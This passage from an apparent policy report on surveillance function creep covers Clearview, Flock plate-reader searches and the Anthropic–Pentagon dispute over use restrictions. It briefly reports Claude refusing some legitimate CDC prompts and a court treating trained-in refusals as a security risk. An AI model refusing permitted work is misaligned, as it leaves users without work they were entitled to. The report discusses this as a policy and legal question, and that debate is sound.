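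Other police forces were less impressed. Fort Wayne, Indiana, paid for the software but seldom got a match, because images from ordinary crime scenes were often too poor. In a small test for BuzzFeed News, two searches for computer-generated faces returned images of real people. Even when a match was correct, detectives might have identified the person without the software, and the trials did not test this. The trials had no stated purpose to measure results against, and in many agencies nobody in charge knew about them.

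### Settlements, fines and government customers

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview in Illinois in 2020 under the state's biometric privacy law. In a May 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies and individuals in the United States. It also agreed not to sell access to state and local agencies in Illinois for five years, and to stop offering free trials to police officers without their employers' approval. Because the settlement ended most private sales but allowed government sales outside Illinois, it made the company more dependent on police and security agencies.

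A separate group of class actions, brought by people who said that Clearview had misused their photographs, remains unresolved after a federal appeals court threw out a settlement in July 2026. *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn't represent everyone involved, judges say* (Bilyk, 2026) reports that the judges held that the lawyers had not represented everyone involved. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* adds that the court wanted a representative of the nationwide class to agree before a judge approved such "meager" benefits.

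European regulators have tried to stop Clearview's data collection. The Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Britain's regulator fined it about £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete the data of UK residents. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview was still fighting that decision in October 2026, arguing that its technology does not monitor people's behaviour and that a deletion order could end its business. In *60 miliard tváří*, a Czech article on face search companies, Vlačihová calls the case a test of how well Europe can enforce the GDPR and judges that it is going badly so far.

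American agencies meanwhile continue to buy Clearview's service. ICE signed a $224,000 contract in August 2020, and Cushing and Masnick, who write for the technology site Techdirt, still described it as a paying customer in July 2026. The Bureau of Indian Affairs, which polices many Native American reservations, published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person investigations without competitive bidding. Kimery (2026) reports in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the bureau had already been using Clearview for months. Clearview may also expand the product. In *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*, Kimery (2026) describes a prototype that could follow a face match with automated research into the person's background and associates.

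### How a Flock search crosses the country

Flock, founded in 2017, sells cheap solar-powered cameras that connect wirelessly. Many customers are private. A neighbourhood association can put a camera at its entrance, and a shop can record cars in its car park. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025) explains that these customers can choose to share their data automatically with the police, as the retailers Home Depot and Lowe's do. The police department in Yakima, Washington, had access to cameras at 92 Lowe's stores, including some in other states. Flock maintains that private customers cannot search police cameras in return.

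This arrangement gives the police cameras that no council has debated or paid for. Home doorbells nearly became another source of video. Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, planned to connect Flock to a service through which police ask residents for video, but cancelled the plan after a Super Bowl advertisement drew attention to how such networks could be used. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the link had never gone live.

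By August 2026 Flock had more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Flock CEO outlines policy changes after uproar over ‘surveillance’ network*. Each customer's cameras form a separate network, and the customer chooses in its settings who else can search it. A police department can keep its data to itself, share with agencies it selects one by one, or open its network to all agencies within a certain distance, in the same state or across the country. It can turn on national sharing by ticking a single box.

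An officer who wants to find a car enters its plate or a description, such as its colour and a roof rack, along with a time period and a reason for the search. The system checks every network open to the officer's agency and returns the sightings. According to the digital rights group EFF, officers commonly search thousands of networks even with no reason to think the car has left the area. A single city's cameras can therefore receive hundreds of thousands of searches a month, mostly from officers elsewhere.

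The settings control which agencies may search, but not on whose behalf an officer searches. The Washington researchers identify three ways federal immigration agencies obtained local data in 2025.

| Route | How it worked | Findings in Washington state |
|---|---|---|
| Front door | A local agency shared its network directly with the US Border Patrol | at least eight agencies |
| Back door | The Border Patrol searched a network whose owner had not explicitly authorised it | at least ten police departments |
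| Side door | An officer with access searched on behalf of immigration authorities | one sheriff's office in the state, and many agencies elsewhere |

### Immigration, abortion and protest searches

Flock logs each search with the names of the user and agency, the plate, the time, the stated reason and the number of networks searched. Every customer can download a list of the outside searches that reached its cameras. Because a national search reaches thousands of networks, one small town's log can show searches by police across the country.

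Anonymous researchers obtained the Flock search log of Danville, Illinois, through a public records request and gave it to reporters. In May 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had made for federal authorities or with a possible immigration purpose. Officers had typed reasons such as "ICE" and "illegal immigration". ICE had no contract with Flock at the time.

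In Washington state, the university researchers asked 48 law enforcement agencies for their records and had received some from 35 by October 2025. They found that the Border Patrol had searched the data of at least 17 agencies. State law bars police from using local resources for civil immigration enforcement, but not every search broke that law. Some stated reasons suggested criminal investigations, such as "narcotics trafficking", while others were vague, such as "targeting".

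The log from Prosser, a small town in Washington, also included a search by a Texas sheriff's office in May 2025 with the reason "had an abortion, search for female". Abortion is legal in Washington and almost entirely banned in Texas. According to later reporting, the Texas officers considered charging the woman. Flock replied in its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025) that it knew of no credible case in which anyone had used its technology to prosecute a woman over reproductive healthcare. That may be true, but Prosser residents had still helped pay for cameras that Texas officers used in this search.

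EFF collected a much larger set of records, covering more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. Hundreds of the searches concerned political protests. In its review of the year, EFF reported that more than 80 agencies had used slurs or stereotypes about Romani people in their searches, often without mentioning a suspected crime. According to EFF, police elsewhere used plate readers for trivial matters, such as checking whether a pupil lived in the right school district and investigating loud music.

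### The pilot with federal agencies

In August 2025 a Colorado television station, 9News, found that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the parent agency of the Border Patrol, could search Flock cameras directly. Flock described the access as part of a pilot. Data from three police departments then showed that CBP regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras, according to 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*. One department said it had not known it was sharing data with CBP.

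Flock's chief executive admitted on 25 August that the company had run "limited pilots" with CBP and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a division of ICE, and that some of its public statements had been inaccurate. Langley (2025), in *Ensuring Local Compliance*, says the pilots were meant to help fight human trafficking and fentanyl distribution. Flock had not created separate permissions for federal users, so local agencies could not easily tell whom they were giving access to. Flock had paused all federal pilots the week before this admission.

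Illinois's secretary of state had added to the pressure by finding in an audit that CBP had been able to search cameras there in breach of state law, according to The Record's *License-plate reader company pauses work with federal agencies after backlash*. Senator Ron Wyden later revealed in a letter that the Secret Service and the Navy's criminal investigators also had access, and that HSI had made nearly 200 searches, according to 404 Media's *ICE, Secret Service, Navy All Had Access to Flock's Nationwide Network*.

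Flock now labels federal users clearly and has removed them from the statewide and national search options. In October 2025 it said that customers had complete control over sharing and that it never shared their data without their knowledge or permission. This is hard to reconcile with its August statement. The Washington researchers could not establish whether the ten "back door" departments had enabled the national search option. If they had, Flock could argue that they agreed to share widely, but a police chief could hardly give informed consent to a federal pilot that the company had not disclosed.

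After the pause, local officers still ran searches on behalf of federal agents. In records that ran to January 2026, 404 Media found that Florida's Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission, which polices hunting and fishing, had run searches for ICE that reached more than 5,000 networks. Flock has also introduced filters that block certain search terms in states that prohibit immigration or abortion searches, but an officer can get around them by typing "investigation".

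### New safeguards and old contracts

In 2026 attention shifted to officers who used the cameras for private ends, such as stalking. A Washington Post investigation, republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that some officers in misuse cases had often looked up cars without linking the searches to a criminal investigation. On 13 August, Flock announced several changes, which Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, sets out:

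- a default retention period of 7 days instead of 30, with an option to preserve specific records for an investigation;
- a setting that lets a city admit outside searches only for chosen types of offence;
- a compulsory case code for police searches by the end of 2026, except in emergencies;
- compulsory software that looks for suspicious search patterns, also by the end of the year, with automatic suspension of the user.

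The detection software appears to work in at least some cases, since Flock links it to the arrests of several officers. But the company keeps its criteria secret so that officers cannot evade them, which also prevents outsiders from judging what the software misses. The shorter retention period applies to existing customers only if they choose it. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm suing two cities over plate readers, called the changes "window dressing", partly because understaffed police departments would still be checking themselves. Semafor's *Flock tightens guardrails* points to another gap, because Flock also has private customers.

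Several states acted within weeks. On 28 August, Texas's governor barred state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras, and three days later Florida's transport department banned all plate readers from state highways, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026). Both states have Republican governors, so opposition had spread beyond cities worried about deportations. Arizona's attorney general also opened a review of Flock (O'Sullivan, *Attorney general launches review of Flock, privacy concerns*, 2026).

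Some states already had laws on sharing. Illinois requires outside agencies to promise in writing that they will not use its data to enforce abortion or immigration laws, and California bans sharing plate data outside the state. The Washington researchers cite evidence of regular violations of both rules. In a letter to Californian agencies, Flock Safety admitted that out-of-state sharing had occurred there and said that it had disabled national search, one route for such sharing, for all of them. The state's attorney general had sued the city of El Cajon in October 2025 over continued sharing.

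Private lawsuits are increasing too. Flock had faced 23 in federal court by late August 2026, according to Law Street Media's *Federal Courts Emerge as New Battleground*. On 3 December, Richards (2026) reported in *Class action claims Flock shared California drivers' plate data with ICE* that a newer class action alleges the company let federal and out-of-state agencies search Californian data. The courts have not yet decided whether the allegation is true.

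The best count of cancellations is the Institute for Justice (2026) database, which listed 284 local governments on 22 October 2026. It includes those that had cancelled or declined to renew a plate-reader contract with any company since the start of 2025, but not those that only paused their cameras or changed supplier. Newburgh, New York, seems to appear twice, so the true figure may be slightly lower. San Diego's vote came too late to be included. According to TechSpot, a tracker by the campaign group Secure Justice showed that 214 places had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026.

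Even 284 is less than 5 per cent of the more than 6,000 municipalities that Flock counts as customers. But each departure makes the network less useful to the rest, which Richmond, Virginia, gave as its reason for leaving. Other places cited cost, residents' objections or distrust of the company. Hutto, Texas, objected that outside agencies did not have to follow its police department's rules. Cameras sometimes keep recording after a contract ends. Hughes (2026), in *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer, Keeps Cameras In Service*, reports that some police departments have had to unplug or remove cameras themselves after Flock ignored requests to take them down.

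### The evidence on crimes solved

Flock says its technology helps to solve more than a million crimes a year, and that in July 2026 it detected over 1,000 missing people and 20,000 stolen cars. Jacksonville Today reports that police also credit the cameras with finding suspects in violent crimes. Some cities have kept them for that reason. *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) names Dunwoody, Georgia, as one of these cities, in contrast to Mountain View, California, which voted unanimously to end its contract after discovering unauthorised access.

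Plate readers can find stolen cars, but neither Flock's total nor the San Diego police figures show how many crimes would have gone unsolved without the cameras. The Washington researchers cite three studies to show that the readers' effectiveness is disputed, along with a separate, favourable study by Flock's own representatives. Secure Justice helped produce one of the three, so both sides have an interest in the research. Hundreds of places have now cancelled and switched off their cameras on known dates, so researchers could run a better test by comparing crime-solving rates there with those in similar places that kept theirs on.

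Mistakes are also hard to count. Flock reports fewer than nine errors for every million alerts, but it counts only the errors people tell it about. In Los Angeles, a city audit found that police had investigated 161 car owners in two months because Flock had wrongly flagged their vehicles as stolen. The two figures are not directly comparable, since a camera can read a plate correctly but match it to an outdated list of stolen cars. The city's police decided in July 2026 not to renew their contract, mainly because of a dispute over who would own the data.

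### The logs as evidence

Almost everything the public knows about contested Flock searches comes from the logs. Reporters used them to find the immigration searches, and they helped expose the extent of the federal pilot. The logs also led police in Renton, Auburn and Lakewood, near Seattle, to change their systems. These departments could have downloaded the logs at any time, but they made the changes within days of learning from the university researchers that the Border Patrol had searched their data, according to Government Technology's *Feds Searched Security Systems at Washington Police Agencies*.

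Clearview also recorded every search, but its records stayed with the company until someone leaked them. Outsiders could obtain Flock's logs because public agencies held copies and state law gave people a right to request them. If only the supplier or the police had been able to read the logs, the same searches would have been recorded, but nothing would have been corrected.

A log still does little to prevent harm, because the officer already knows where the car was. The log also doesn't record what the search found. Officers write the reason themselves, so the first investigations depended on people who typed "ICE" because they saw nothing to hide. After the publicity, a careful officer would choose another word. A proposed class action in Georgia concerns searches with no recorded reason. The man who filed it alleges that deputies tracked his car for months while he was suing their sheriff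 (Torpey, 2026, *Georgia Man Says Deputies Used Flock Cameras to Track Him*).

The logs can also differ from the settings. Renton's sharing report listed 91 organisations that had opened their networks to its police, but its officers' searches reached as many as 6,511 networks. The department's own network was supposedly open only to agencies within the state, but the Border Patrol searched it. The researchers concluded that outsiders could not determine who had access to what, and that the departments' own administrators might struggle to.

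Access to the logs also depends on local officials. Five Washington cities refused to release records of outside searches, arguing that these were not public records because the police had never reviewed them. Under that reasoning, a department can keep its log secret by not reading it. Another Washington city, Sedro-Woolley, said it had no records to disclose because it had never run the reports.

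## General-purpose AI models and defence contracts

Flock could switch off national search for its Californian customers because it runs the network they use. An AI developer may have much less control once the armed forces have installed its model on their own classified systems. Its main remaining control is its use policy, the written rules on what customers may do with the model.

Developers first sold general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude as civilian products for writing, programming and answering questions. A model that can summarise a company's emails can also summarise intercepted ones. A use policy therefore has to limit what the model is used for, as purpose limitation does for personal data. Purpose limitation is law, but a developer can rewrite its general use policy at any time. It needs a customer's agreement only to change terms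 negotiated with that customer.

### How a developer can enforce its rules

A developer can enforce its usage terms by treating a violation as a breach of contract, training the model to refuse certain requests, or cutting off the customer's access. The contract helps only if the developer finds out about the breach. Training the model to refuse doesn't require the developer to monitor use, but models sometimes refuse legitimate requests too. The developer can easily cut off access if the model runs on its own servers, but may be unable to if it runs on the customer's.

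Anthropic had little besides its contract to limit how the US Defense Department, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, used Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, while Claude Gov, the version for national security users, only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model that the department has installed. The court called the policy on military work "a purely contractual limit". If an analyst had broken that policy, Anthropic would probably have found out only from the department, a contractor or a leak.

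### OpenAI and Google rewrite their rules

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies listed "military and warfare" among the banned activities with a high risk of physical harm. On 10 January, OpenAI published a new version without those words. The new version still banned harming people and developing or using weapons. OpenAI explained that some national security work fitted its mission, such as a project on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Read literally, the old rule banned all military use, while the new one allowed any that didn't involve weapons or harm. That limit is harder to apply because armed forces' logistics and intelligence work supports the use of force.

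Google made its pledge in 2018, when employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The company promised not to pursue weapons, or surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. On 4 February 2025 it removed the whole list of applications it would not pursue, and instead promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security. The pledge limited what Google itself would build, so it was not strictly a use policy.

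Both companies made these changes on their own authority. OpenAI only had to edit a web page, whereas a German minister who wanted truck toll data for the police needed parliament's approval. The nearest of the five grades is "loosened by law", although here the company that wrote the rule was also entitled to loosen it.

Anthropic also relaxed its terms for government customers. By January 2026, its policy for the department's suppliers allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

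### From a prototype to production

In July 2025 the Defense Department announced prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's was to run for two years and integrate AI across the department. Under such agreements, a prototype can be a new military application of an existing commercial product. The agreements fall outside most ordinary procurement rules, which helps the department attract companies that rarely work in defence.

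Section 4022 of Title 10 of the US Code allows the department to follow a prototype with a production contract without holding another competition, provided that it chose the company for the prototype through competitive procedures and the company completed the project successfully. A company that has adapted its product therefore doesn't have to bid again for the same work. But the condition that the prototype succeed does not require anyone to reconsider what the product may be used for, and without a new tender, rivals and critics lose an opportunity to object. The public also has trouble seeing the terms. The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's dealings with all four companies, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

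Government use of Claude had grown in steps. Intelligence and defence agencies began using it in 2024, and the department got Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners in March 2025. Anthropic also received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In August 2025 it agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of the federal government. The district court found no sign that the department saw the restrictions as a security risk during this time. The restrictions became a problem when the department wanted to expand its use of the model again.

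### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

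On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible, such as comparing millions of lawfully obtained records that no team of analysts would have time to read. Its objection to autonomous weapons was technical. It did not think Claude could yet reliably identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and fire.

The department objected to a supplier having a say in how it used Claude, but it did not defend either use as such. It had said that it did not intend to use Claude for them, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later testified that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's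 chief executive, maintained that the company had never objected to particular military operations.

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the language. If it did not, the department would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one would treat Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei, who had already offered to help the department move to another supplier, publicly refused on 26 February.

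OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the day the deadline expired. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, and that the department already reflected both principles in law and policy. If the agreement forbids only what current law and policy forbid, it places no new limits on the department, which could later gain more freedom by changing its policy. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI and had just lost the Pentagon as a customer, dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

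### A ban that reached beyond the department

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, which would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

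Anthropic was formally designated a "supply chain risk" on 3 March. The term comes from laws meant to stop anyone from sabotaging government computer systems or planting hidden functions in them. Michael set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memo, warning that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also complained that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The department's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

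The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies quickly stopped using Claude, and more than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had used two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief, and the company had to challenge them in different courts.

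| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts | an adversary's | any person's |
| Court | federal district court in northern California | federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | unlawful, 27 August 2026 | lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Latest known position | set aside | in force, with a request for rehearing pending |

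In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled against them in August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. Section 3252 concerns sabotage by an adversary, and she found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. Hegseth also had no authority to order other companies to boycott Anthropic.

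The government's conduct hurt its case. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on using its new model, Mythos, to defend computer systems. The government also stopped arguing that Anthropic could shut Claude down in the middle of an operation and warned instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned". But the department tests each new version before using it, and it conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. However, Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his powers, and the ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

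In April, the D.C. Circuit appeals court had refused to suspend the other designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict. The majority in the court's September judgment, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), found ample support for treating Claude as a risk under section 4713. It held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

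The majority relied partly on restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The district court had given similar evidence much less weight. Claude had refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because they were using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. The dispute over the operation arose from an unnamed Anthropic executive's remark to a software supplier, and Amodei had assured the department that the company did not object to the use. These incidents are weak evidence that Claude Gov would fail in combat.

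The majority's more general worry is harder to dismiss. A developer that trains a model to follow broad principles cannot predict every refusal, and a commander is even less able to. But this is true of any developer that trains its models to refuse, so it is a poor reason to single out Anthropic.

The ruling also gives developers a reason not to build restrictions into their models, since a court may accept such a restriction as evidence of a security risk. But if they put a restriction only in the contract, they may have no way to check that a military customer follows it.

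### The position in December 2026

The exclusion under section 4713 still applies to the department and to contractors' work for it. The California ruling protects Anthropic's other business, including sales to civilian agencies and to defence contractors for unrelated work. Even so, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* quotes lawyers who advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that uses one AI system throughout the company may find dropping them simpler than proving which projects involved Claude.

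Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree. The prediction is based on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is a small sample.

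By June the department was already testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that the department was about to finish moving its classified work and had begun to deploy models tuned for military use. The move was somewhat late, as the 180-day deadline had expired in early September. A rehearing could restore Anthropic's right to compete for defence work, but it would not oblige the department to buy Claude or accept the two bans.

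Anthropic's bans held for Claude, because the company kept them despite losing the department as a customer and facing penalties well beyond the contract. The department provisionally counts as having bypassed them, because it took its work to suppliers that did not insist on them. No one is known to have used a rival model for mass surveillance of Americans or to kill without human control, but outsiders would have trouble finding out.

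### Whether a supplier should restrict lawful uses

Supporters of the department argue that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces operate, and that a company has no mandate to add rules. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that the armed forces cannot plan around an essential tool if its supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The wording of the bans adds to the difficulty. "Mass surveillance" has no agreed threshold, and weapons can be autonomous to different degrees, so somebody has to interpret the terms, perhaps in the middle of an operation. If Michael's account of the December meeting is accurate, Anthropic wanted a part in such decisions, but the account is one negotiator's recollection, given after the dispute had reached court.

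On the other hand, a developer usually knows more than its customer about where a model fails, and has good reason not to sell it for a task it considers unsafe. "Lawful" can also be a low standard for a new technology. San Diego's police broke no known rule when they began using traffic sensors to investigate crimes, because no rule had been written for that use. The defence department said it did not want Claude for either purpose, so the bans would probably have restricted it little in practice, although it could reply that the principle mattered more than these two uses.

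Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and Anthropic accepted that the department could use another supplier. They disagree about whether a supplier can keep both the contract and its restrictions, and about what the government may do to one that refuses. On the second point, 17 former officials from both parties sided with Anthropic. In an article of 21 October, Vincent (2026) quotes their warning that the appeals ruling will "threaten all defense contractors". A supplier that can lose only the contract can still refuse a use it thinks dangerous, but few could risk refusing if it meant being cut off from every other company that works for the military.

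A restriction that both sides agree to in advance is an ordinary contract term, and it seems reasonable for a supplier to ask for one. A supplier's right to approve individual operations would be much harder to justify. Even a well-drafted restriction covers only one company's product and lasts only as long as the company is willing to lose business over it. Congress could forbid either use, regardless of which model the department bought.

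## Which limits held across the cases

Only the German ban on police use of truck toll data held completely. The table rates how well the main limit in each case held, and the last column gives the date of the newest evidence.

| Case | First purpose | Security use | What carried over | Limit | Outcome | Last checked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trento | urban security, then research | tools to alert police | data, infrastructure | GDPR's need for a legal basis | Held only after a breach | November 2025 |
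| iBorderCtrl | border research | lie detection at borders, never adopted | nothing in service | need for a legal basis | Never tested | 2026 |
| San Diego sensors | traffic and parking | criminal investigations | data, infrastructure | none known in 2018 | No limit to grade | September 2020 |
| San Diego plate readers | policing | searches by outside agencies, sharing with federal ones | infrastructure, norms | state ban on sharing, duty to report, annual council review | Held only after a breach | November 2026 |
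| London congestion charge | road charging | national security, then any crime | data, infrastructure | use for charging only | Loosened by law | February 2026 |
| London ULEZ | emission charging | bulk police feed, not yet given | nothing in bulk | mayor's conditions | Never tested | February 2026 |
| German truck toll | road charging | sought for criminal investigations | nothing | statutory bar of 2004 | Held | December 2026 |
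| TraceTogether | contact tracing | one murder inquiry | nothing useful | minister's assurance, then the 2021 law | Bypassed, then never tested | April 2024 |
| COVIDSafe | contact tracing | none known by police | nothing known | federal ban | Never tested | November 2022 |
| SafeWA | contact tracing | two violent crime inquiries | data | state's promise, then a statute | Held only after a breach | June 2021 |
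| luca | contact tracing | search for witnesses | data | statutory bar of 2020 | Held only after a breach | March 2022 |
| French video analysis | security at events | permanent sites | infrastructure, norms | end date, events only | Loosened by law | September 2026 |
| Clearview in Alameda | photos shared online | police face searches | data | city ban | Bypassed | 2021 |
| Flock | local crime | immigration and out-of-state searches | data, infrastructure | state rules on sharing | Bypassed | December 2026 |
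| OpenAI and Google | civilian AI products | defence work | infrastructure | company rules | Loosened by the companies | February 2025 |
| Anthropic | civilian AI products | defence work | infrastructure | two contractual bans | Bypassed, provisionally | November 2026 |

### A Dutch law with most of the limits at once

The Netherlands put most of these limits into one law. Since 1 January 2019, section 126jj of the Code of Criminal Procedure has let the police record every vehicle that passes certain cameras and keep the plate, place, time and photograph for 28 days. Although the police have run the scheme from the start rather than taking it over from civilian use, it shows how well the limits hold when legislators choose them in advance.

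Officers may search the records only to investigate crimes that allow pre-trial detention or to find a fugitive, and a public prosecutor must order each search. Before releasing a photograph, they must disguise recognisable people. The law also called for a yearly privacy audit and an evaluation, and it was to expire after three years unless a royal decree provided otherwise.

WODC's *Evaluation of ANPR legislation* (2021), by the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, counted 919 fixed cameras at 461 locations. The cameras recorded an average of 5 million passing vehicles a day in 2020. By the second quarter of 2026 there were at least 1,176 locations, according to Privacy First (2026), a court pleading by a campaign group suing the state over the law. If both counts define a location the same way, the number of locations has grown to about two and a half times the earlier figure. The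 Dutch police's camera plan (Politie, 2026) shows that the scheme was still running in the third quarter of 2026.

### General rules and named prohibitions

The German toll offers the clearest comparison between purpose limitation and a statutory bar, because the law's wording changed while the data and the police interest in it stayed much the same. Only the second wording, which expressly overrode general investigative powers, prevented police access to the data.

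Purpose limitation did restrain Trento, because the city had no legal power to use its recordings for research. A prosecutor investigating a crime usually does have the legal power to use such recordings. WODC explains that police in the Netherlands can obtain plate data from commercial and environmental cameras on a prosecutor's order, which is useful because some of these cameras stand where the police have none. Purpose limitation therefore restrains cities that want to experiment much more than it restrains criminal investigations.

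Even an explicit prohibition depends on the people who hold the data to enforce it. Dutch investigators wanted photographs that showed the people in the cars, and prosecutors demanded them under general powers meant for evidence such as other people's camera footage. The officers who ran the searches were usually able to explain why they could not comply. But in three confirmed cases, senior police or prosecution officials ordered the photographs released. The police and the prosecution service then agreed that the law allowed no exceptions, and WODC knew of no further releases.

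This is close to "held only after a breach", except that the police and prosecutors corrected themselves without outside pressure. The problem may also have been wider than three cases. NL Times' *Number plate cameras also used to scan motorists' faces* (2021) relays a newspaper's account of an internal police report. According to that report, the police had used highway cameras to photograph drivers and passengers for five years without a legal basis.

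Dutch officers' superiors could order them to hand over the pictures, whereas Germany's toll operator is outside the police hierarchy. The health office in Mainz was also independent of the police but helped them anyway. The same ban applied in Bavaria, where briefings on it may explain the better record. A statutory bar seems to work best if it expressly overrides general powers and if the holder of the data knows the rule and does not answer to the police.

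Anthropic's bans also named the prohibited uses, but they applied only to Anthropic's customers. The Defense Department could look for other suppliers, whereas German investigators could not go elsewhere because there was only one toll operator.

### Technical limits on storage

The contact-tracing systems suggest that not recording data protects people better than encrypting it. When a system does record sensitive data, it matters when the safeguard is applied. By 2024, Dutch software automatically covered the windscreen with an opaque green block when an officer retrieved a photograph, according to the district court in The Hague (Rechtbank Den Haag, 2024). Privacy First objects that the software does this only on retrieval, so the original pictures remain in the database. WODC had noted that blurring the pictures on arrival would reduce the risk of releasing them. Officers would also not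 have to refuse a superior who wants an exception.

A retention limit works only if it covers every copy. The Dutch database destroys its records after 28 days, but some officers kept search results on their own computers, and copies often remained in the sent folder of a shared mailbox. The deadline also led investigators to request data early, before they knew what they needed, and they usually asked for more than was strictly necessary. A retention limit therefore needs a rule for exported data, though these problems are a poor reason to keep everyone's records longer.

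Limiting what software can search, unlike limiting what it stores, may lead officers to release more data. The Dutch system could not search for a plate that had appeared at several crime scenes, so officers released all the plates recorded at those places and investigators looked for matches themselves. WODC pointed out that a built-in search would release less unnecessary data. But it would also make such searches easier, and the police might run more of them.

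### What happens when a power is due to expire

France's end date stopped video analysis for almost a year before parliament revived and widened it. Counterterrorism law has a longer record of such end dates, known as sunset clauses. Blackbourn (2016), in *Do sunset clauses work?*, found that they had rarely ended the powers concerned in British and Australian terrorism laws. Blackbourn argues that their purpose is accountability, because they make parliament revisit laws it may have passed in haste during a crisis.

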